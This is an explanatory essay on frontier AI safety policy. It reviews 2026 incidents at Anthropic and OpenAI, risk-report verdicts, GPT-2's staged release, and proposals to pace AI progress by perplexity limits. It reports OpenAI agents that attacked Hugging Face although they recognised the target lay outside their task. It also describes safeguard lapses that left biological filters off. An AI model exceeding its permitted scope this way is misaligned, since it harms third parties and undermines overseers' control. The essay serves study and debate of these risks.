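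About 50,000 people used the platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and they had around 133 million exchanges with models whose biological filters were off. Most of these users could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had recruited and vetted the users, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even the relatively unskilled attackers covered by Anthropic's lower biological threshold. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the records that would have revealed the problem.

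Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from contractors whose job was to try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts of the contractors' attempts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful applications.

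This is fairly reassuring, but the search was weakest at detecting deliberate attacks. Anthropic thinks that someone planning to build a weapon could probably have got a job with a vendor testing the models in this way. Such a person's questions would have looked like ordinary work. Finding nothing in 30 transcripts does not rule out, at 95% confidence, that nearly a tenth of such transcripts are concerning (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). It may also be hard to tell a dangerous contractor from a diligent one by reading a transcript.

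Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Even so, it now rates the February risk "low", in part because the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" seem more likely. A separate failure supports that concern. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to its models for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without biological filters.

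### Did the "low" verdicts survive?

None of these failures led to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes that the ratings that rose went no higher than "low". A defender could say that events have so far proved the verdicts right.

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose one assessor puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%. The first expects a year without one with 99.9% probability and the second with 95%. If both estimates seemed equally plausible beforehand, such a year raises the probability that the first is right from 50% to about 51% (0.999/(0.999 + 0.95)).

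The incidents tell us more about the reasons behind the verdicts, and some of the details support the verdicts' defenders. Claude kept to its assigned tasks, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide the evidence. Anthropic found that the filters on a public model would have blocked the three attacks it studied in depth, and OpenAI thinks its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Verdicts about the products customers use have therefore held up better than verdicts about what happens inside the companies. But the most serious misalignment threats Anthropic describes mostly arise inside AI companies.

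Some security experts doubt that the Hugging Face attack involved misalignment. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who said that the model "was doing what it was asked". OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, but only the software in their tasks. Some agents refused to attack Hugging Face because it was outside their task, while others wrote that it was outside their task and attacked it anyway. Poor instructions can't fully explain why agents that recognised the limits ignored them.

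One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The agents involved left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. More capable agents might leave less evidence, giving a company fewer chances to discover that its verdict was wrong before serious harm occurred.

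## Should safety work wait for evidence that current models are dangerous?

Almost nobody in this debate thinks all safety work should wait. Even the best-known sceptics of catastrophic AI risk want more research and reporting now. People disagree mostly about how much evidence a company should need before it takes restrictive measures, such as withholding a model, limiting what security researchers can do with it, or pausing training.

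### The case for evidence first

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets a demanding standard for anyone who wants to restrict models with public weights. They should identify the threat, estimate how much risk there would be without the models, and account for existing defences. They should then show how much risk the models add and how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions. The paper applied this standard to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk the models added.

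This is a good objection to both confident warnings and confident reassurance, because if nobody has measured the marginal risk properly, nobody knows whether it is large or small.

Marginal risk is also a better guide to whether to restrict a particular model than to how much safety work to do. Suppose attackers have a 3% chance of causing a disaster this year with the tools they already have, and a new model would raise it to 3.1%. Withholding the model would reduce the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, whereas a defence that halved the overall risk would reduce it by about 1.5 points. The low marginal risk is therefore a reason to shift effort from restricting the model to building the defence, but not to reduce the total amount of safety work.

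Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) take much the same view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools even when the tools work. That would give people time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose trying to keep powerful models in a few hands, since this concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on a few companies' safeguards. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that work whichever tool an attacker uses. For example, an email filter that catches phishing messages works whether a person or a model wrote them.

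The main reply is that attackers can adopt a tool much faster than a hospital or a bank can. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws by April 2026, and AI-assisted attacks rose markedly only a few months later, from September. But ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of those attacks, so the year's events support Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for general defences more than their timescale.

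They have also moved closer to their critics. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they joined Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, who had written a widely read scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The two groups agreed that alignment is unsolved, that companies should be more transparent, and that governments should watch for a secret, self-accelerating burst of AI progress, though they still disagreed about how likely this is.

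### From "this model cannot" to "this can wait"

A less careful version of the argument is that people need not worry about certain risks simply because models lack certain abilities. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues studied "emergent abilities", which seem to appear in large models without anyone having trained for them. After more than 1,000 experiments, they concluded that these abilities came from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt.

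The University of Bath, where one of the researchers worked, announced the paper with the headline that AI "poses no existential threat to humanity". But in the same announcement, Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, said the results did not mean that AI was no threat at all.

The headline went well beyond the experiments, which were about how the models of the time acquired their abilities. A model that learned to hack by recombining memorised material could still break into a power company. The experiments also could not show what later models would do. Two years later, OpenAI's Astra models were breaking into a carefully secured test network without human help.

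The claim that a model cannot cause a catastrophe supports waiting only if other premises also hold. These include that safeguards can be built before any model becomes dangerous, that somebody will notice when the danger is getting close, and that the work will not become much harder in the meantime. Studying models' inclinations, for example, might become harder if models get better at hiding them.

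All of this is easy to accept for a chess program, but the premise about timing is the weakest for language models. Biosecurity experts expected models to reach one worrying virology score after 2030, and a model had reached it by April 2025. If the timing is uncertain, anyone who wants to wait has to argue that the harm in the meantime would be small or repairable.

### The case for preparing early

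*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should prepare for the largest risks well before they arise. It calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. OpenAI has also argued for acting early, describing a "closing window" for policymakers to set up lasting safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it.

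Suppose a safeguard costs *C*, and *p* is the probability that models will become dangerous before a company that waited for evidence could finish building it. A company that builds it now pays *C*. A company that waits pays nothing if the danger never arrives, but if it does, the company pays *C* and there is also damage *D* in the meantime. Waiting therefore costs *p*(*C* + *D*) on average, so building now is cheaper if *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *D*).

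If the safeguard costs $10 million and the damage would be $490 million, building now is cheaper whenever the probability is above 2%. If the damage would be only $10 million, the probability has to be above 50%. People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about waiting, because someone worried about a pandemic will act on a much smaller probability than someone worried about spam.

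The calculation holds only if the company already knows what to build. If a safeguard designed today has only a one-in-five chance of working against the real threat, the 2% becomes 10%, and in the $10 million case building early would never be worthwhile. Preparing early therefore makes most sense when the harm would be severe and the right safeguard is already fairly clear.

A weakness of this view is that a year without serious harm never seems to count against it, because the danger could always come with the next model. Its supporters should be able to say what would change their minds. If companies repeatedly built good safeguards within weeks of needing them, there would be less reason to start years ahead. OpenAI's 25 days of work on Astra are some evidence of this, but the company was strengthening safeguards it already had. The case for early preparation would also be weaker if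 most early safeguards turned out to address the wrong threat, or if several generations of models made no progress on dangerous tasks.

Language models have quickly become better at hacking, but the evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. More than nine months after Anthropic turned on its filters against biological weapons, it still had neither compelling evidence that the risk was high nor a good case that it was low.

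### What happened with GPT-2

People who think AI companies exaggerate danger often mention GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam. It released a much smaller version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

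*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused, although people found its writing fairly convincing. In one survey, respondents gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI's detector could identify the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company thought was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

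Delaying the release kept the ability from others only briefly. By August 2019, two graduate students had trained and published a model of the same size, using about $50,000 of cloud computing.

Sceptics conclude that OpenAI raised a false alarm and made later warnings harder to believe. The lack of widespread harm before November is weak evidence of a false alarm, because the full GPT-2 model was not yet public. The lack of widespread harm after anyone could download the model is better evidence.

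Defenders of the decision reply that the threat was real but the model was too weak. In 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped several covert influence operations from using its newer models, although using them did not seem to have gained any of the operations a much larger audience. Defenders can also point out that the delay was short and easy to reverse, and that it gave researchers time to study the model.

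Both sides have a point, but we can learn little from GPT-2 about how to handle a possible catastrophe. OpenAI was worried about harms that society already dealt with every day and could mostly repair. In the calculation above, *D* was small, so the company needed a fairly high probability to justify much caution. OpenAI's mistake shows that a developer can misjudge how much harm a new ability will cause even when it describes the ability correctly, but not that a 2% chance of a pandemic is too low to act on.

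### When early requirements get in the way

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, does not think safety work should wait, but he thinks strict requirements written years in advance can make that work worse.

In Karnofsky's experience, a public goal works best if it is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons needed help from people all over the company, many of whom had other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared reason to cooperate. But Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the thresholds for the next level of security within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from state hackers by then without something like a pause, possibly one lasting years. Staff could either try measures that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope that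 models reached the thresholds later.

Karnofsky also felt strong pressure to find that models were below the thresholds, because crossing one could have badly damaged the company. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements, but he worried that its focus on preventing weight theft had drawn effort away from many small, dull security improvements. The failures of 2026 give this worry some support, since better protection against foreign spies would not have prevented them. Anthropic's models got onto the real internet because of a misunderstanding about a test environment, and a setting left its biological filters off for contractors.

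Karnofsky also argues that strict promises bind only the companies cautious enough to make them. He thinks some of Anthropic's rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity. He expects that if Anthropic stopped before it could prove that its models were dangerous, people would see it as alarmist, and rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that stopping alone might be right in some future situation, but does not think anyone can describe that situation well enough in advance to promise to stop.

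Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old safety levels were valuable to outsiders because they bound Anthropic to keep its commitments even when that became burdensome, or at least to admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, Anthropic mainly has to make a strong argument that its models are safe, and it judges the strength of that argument itself. Mowshowitz thinks a company can always convince itself if it wants to badly enough. He also objected that Anthropic no longer promised to keep itself able to pause, so it might be unable to do so when it needed to.

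Mowshowitz had doubted that the new policy's risk reports would be useful, but he had changed his mind by August, because the second report disclosed several alarming things that Anthropic could have kept to itself. Karnofsky had hoped for this kind of disclosure, since a company has less reason to hide bad news when a report does not automatically trigger a pause. Mowshowitz still wanted companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular model should not count. He would let them loosen a rule, because otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one, but he wanted much better reasons for it, especially when a decision about a model is already pending.

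Williams and Freund would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it will not follow. But they note that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, and they fear that other companies will copy its weaker promises but not its risk reports. They argue that if the real problem is that no company can safely slow down alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also suggest firm promises that would be little burden, such as a minimum number of staff for each safety goal, or board approval before the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

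These less demanding promises could address some of both sides' objections. Karnofsky objects mainly to requirements that nobody knows how to meet, and that doesn't justify keeping achievable ones flexible. A company could also announce any change to a threshold six months before it takes effect. It could still correct a bad rule, but the change would come too late to help a model already in testing pass.

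### Agreeing to slow down together

If caution makes a company fall behind its rivals, one solution is for the rivals to be cautious too. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies could loosen the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the proposal is for controlled progress rather than a permanent halt.

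The proposal would partly reverse the burden of proof. Under a rule that waits for evidence of danger, a company may go ahead until somebody shows that its model could do serious harm. Under the proposal, a company would have to stop at the first limit, even if nobody had found anything dangerous, unless it could show that people can still monitor what its models do.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it assigned the correct token a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity would be 8, and if it improved to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4. More exactly, perplexity is *e*^*L*, where the loss *L* is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens in a test text, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to each correct token. A limit would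 forbid companies from training models with a perplexity below an agreed number.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. He published OpenAI's scores even though they would help competitors see where the company stood.

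Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with Anthropic's figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports shared measures and preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. But he objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes two further problems that Anthropic raised. A limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the time to find better ways to train models.

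OpenAI's history supports the first objection. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed nearly all of OpenAI's other progress up to late 2025. OpenAI's perplexity scores have improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so the limit would have more effect now.

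Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this gap using models with public weights. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of closed models, progress that now takes a year would take up to about 23 months under a limit (12/0.52). Ivanov is unsure whether it is, and companies that could no longer improve their models' predictions would probably put more effort into other ways of improving them.

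Companies might also game the measure by making a model look worse at prediction than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

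Larsen and colleagues share Anthropic's concern that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the agreement, or everyone lifted the limit at once, models could improve very quickly. Someone could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because they think companies should slow down now and even a temporary delay would help. They would also restrict research into better training methods and have an independent body judge whether companies comply.

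The proposal has larger gaps than its choice of yardstick. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Without checks, a company that keeps to the limit could face the same disadvantage against a rival that secretly exceeds it.

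### Which mistake is worse?

Acting too early has drawbacks. Anthropic's limits on research biology with Mythos 5 may have slowed some scientists' work on vaccines, and most defenders had to wait to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. A company that guards against the wrong threat also wastes effort, and people may stop listening to its warnings.

Acting too late can do much more harm than acting too early, partly because some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, cannot be undone, while an unnecessary restriction can be lifted. Companies therefore have good reason to be more cautious about publishing weights than about offering a model through a service they can switch off. But the harm from acting early is not always reversible either. Lifting a restriction does not help people who died because it delayed a vaccine by a year, or defenders who were attacked before they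 got access to the model.

Some safety work is useful whether or not current models are dangerous. Complete records of what models do will help companies find dangerous behaviour if there is any, and fix ordinary bugs if there isn't. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident months afterwards only because it had kept the transcripts. Basic security and faster patching protect against ordinary criminals as well as advanced models. Better ventilation and faster vaccine production would help against a natural pandemic even if no terrorist ever used a chatbot to make a biological weapon.

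Better tests are especially valuable because they reduce both kinds of mistake. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, observed that if-then commitments can suit people with very different beliefs about AI progress. But these commitments depend on accurate tests, and it warned that tests of models' abilities were not on track to support them.

The value of other safety work depends more on which risks are real. A filter designed for one kind of weapon helps little if the danger comes from another, and a long pause is a very expensive mistake if the models turn out to be harmless. A company can waste less effort by doing the slow preparation early and putting off the disruptive part. For example, it can build and test a filter before using it to block anyone's questions, or practise shutting down a training run without stopping one for months.
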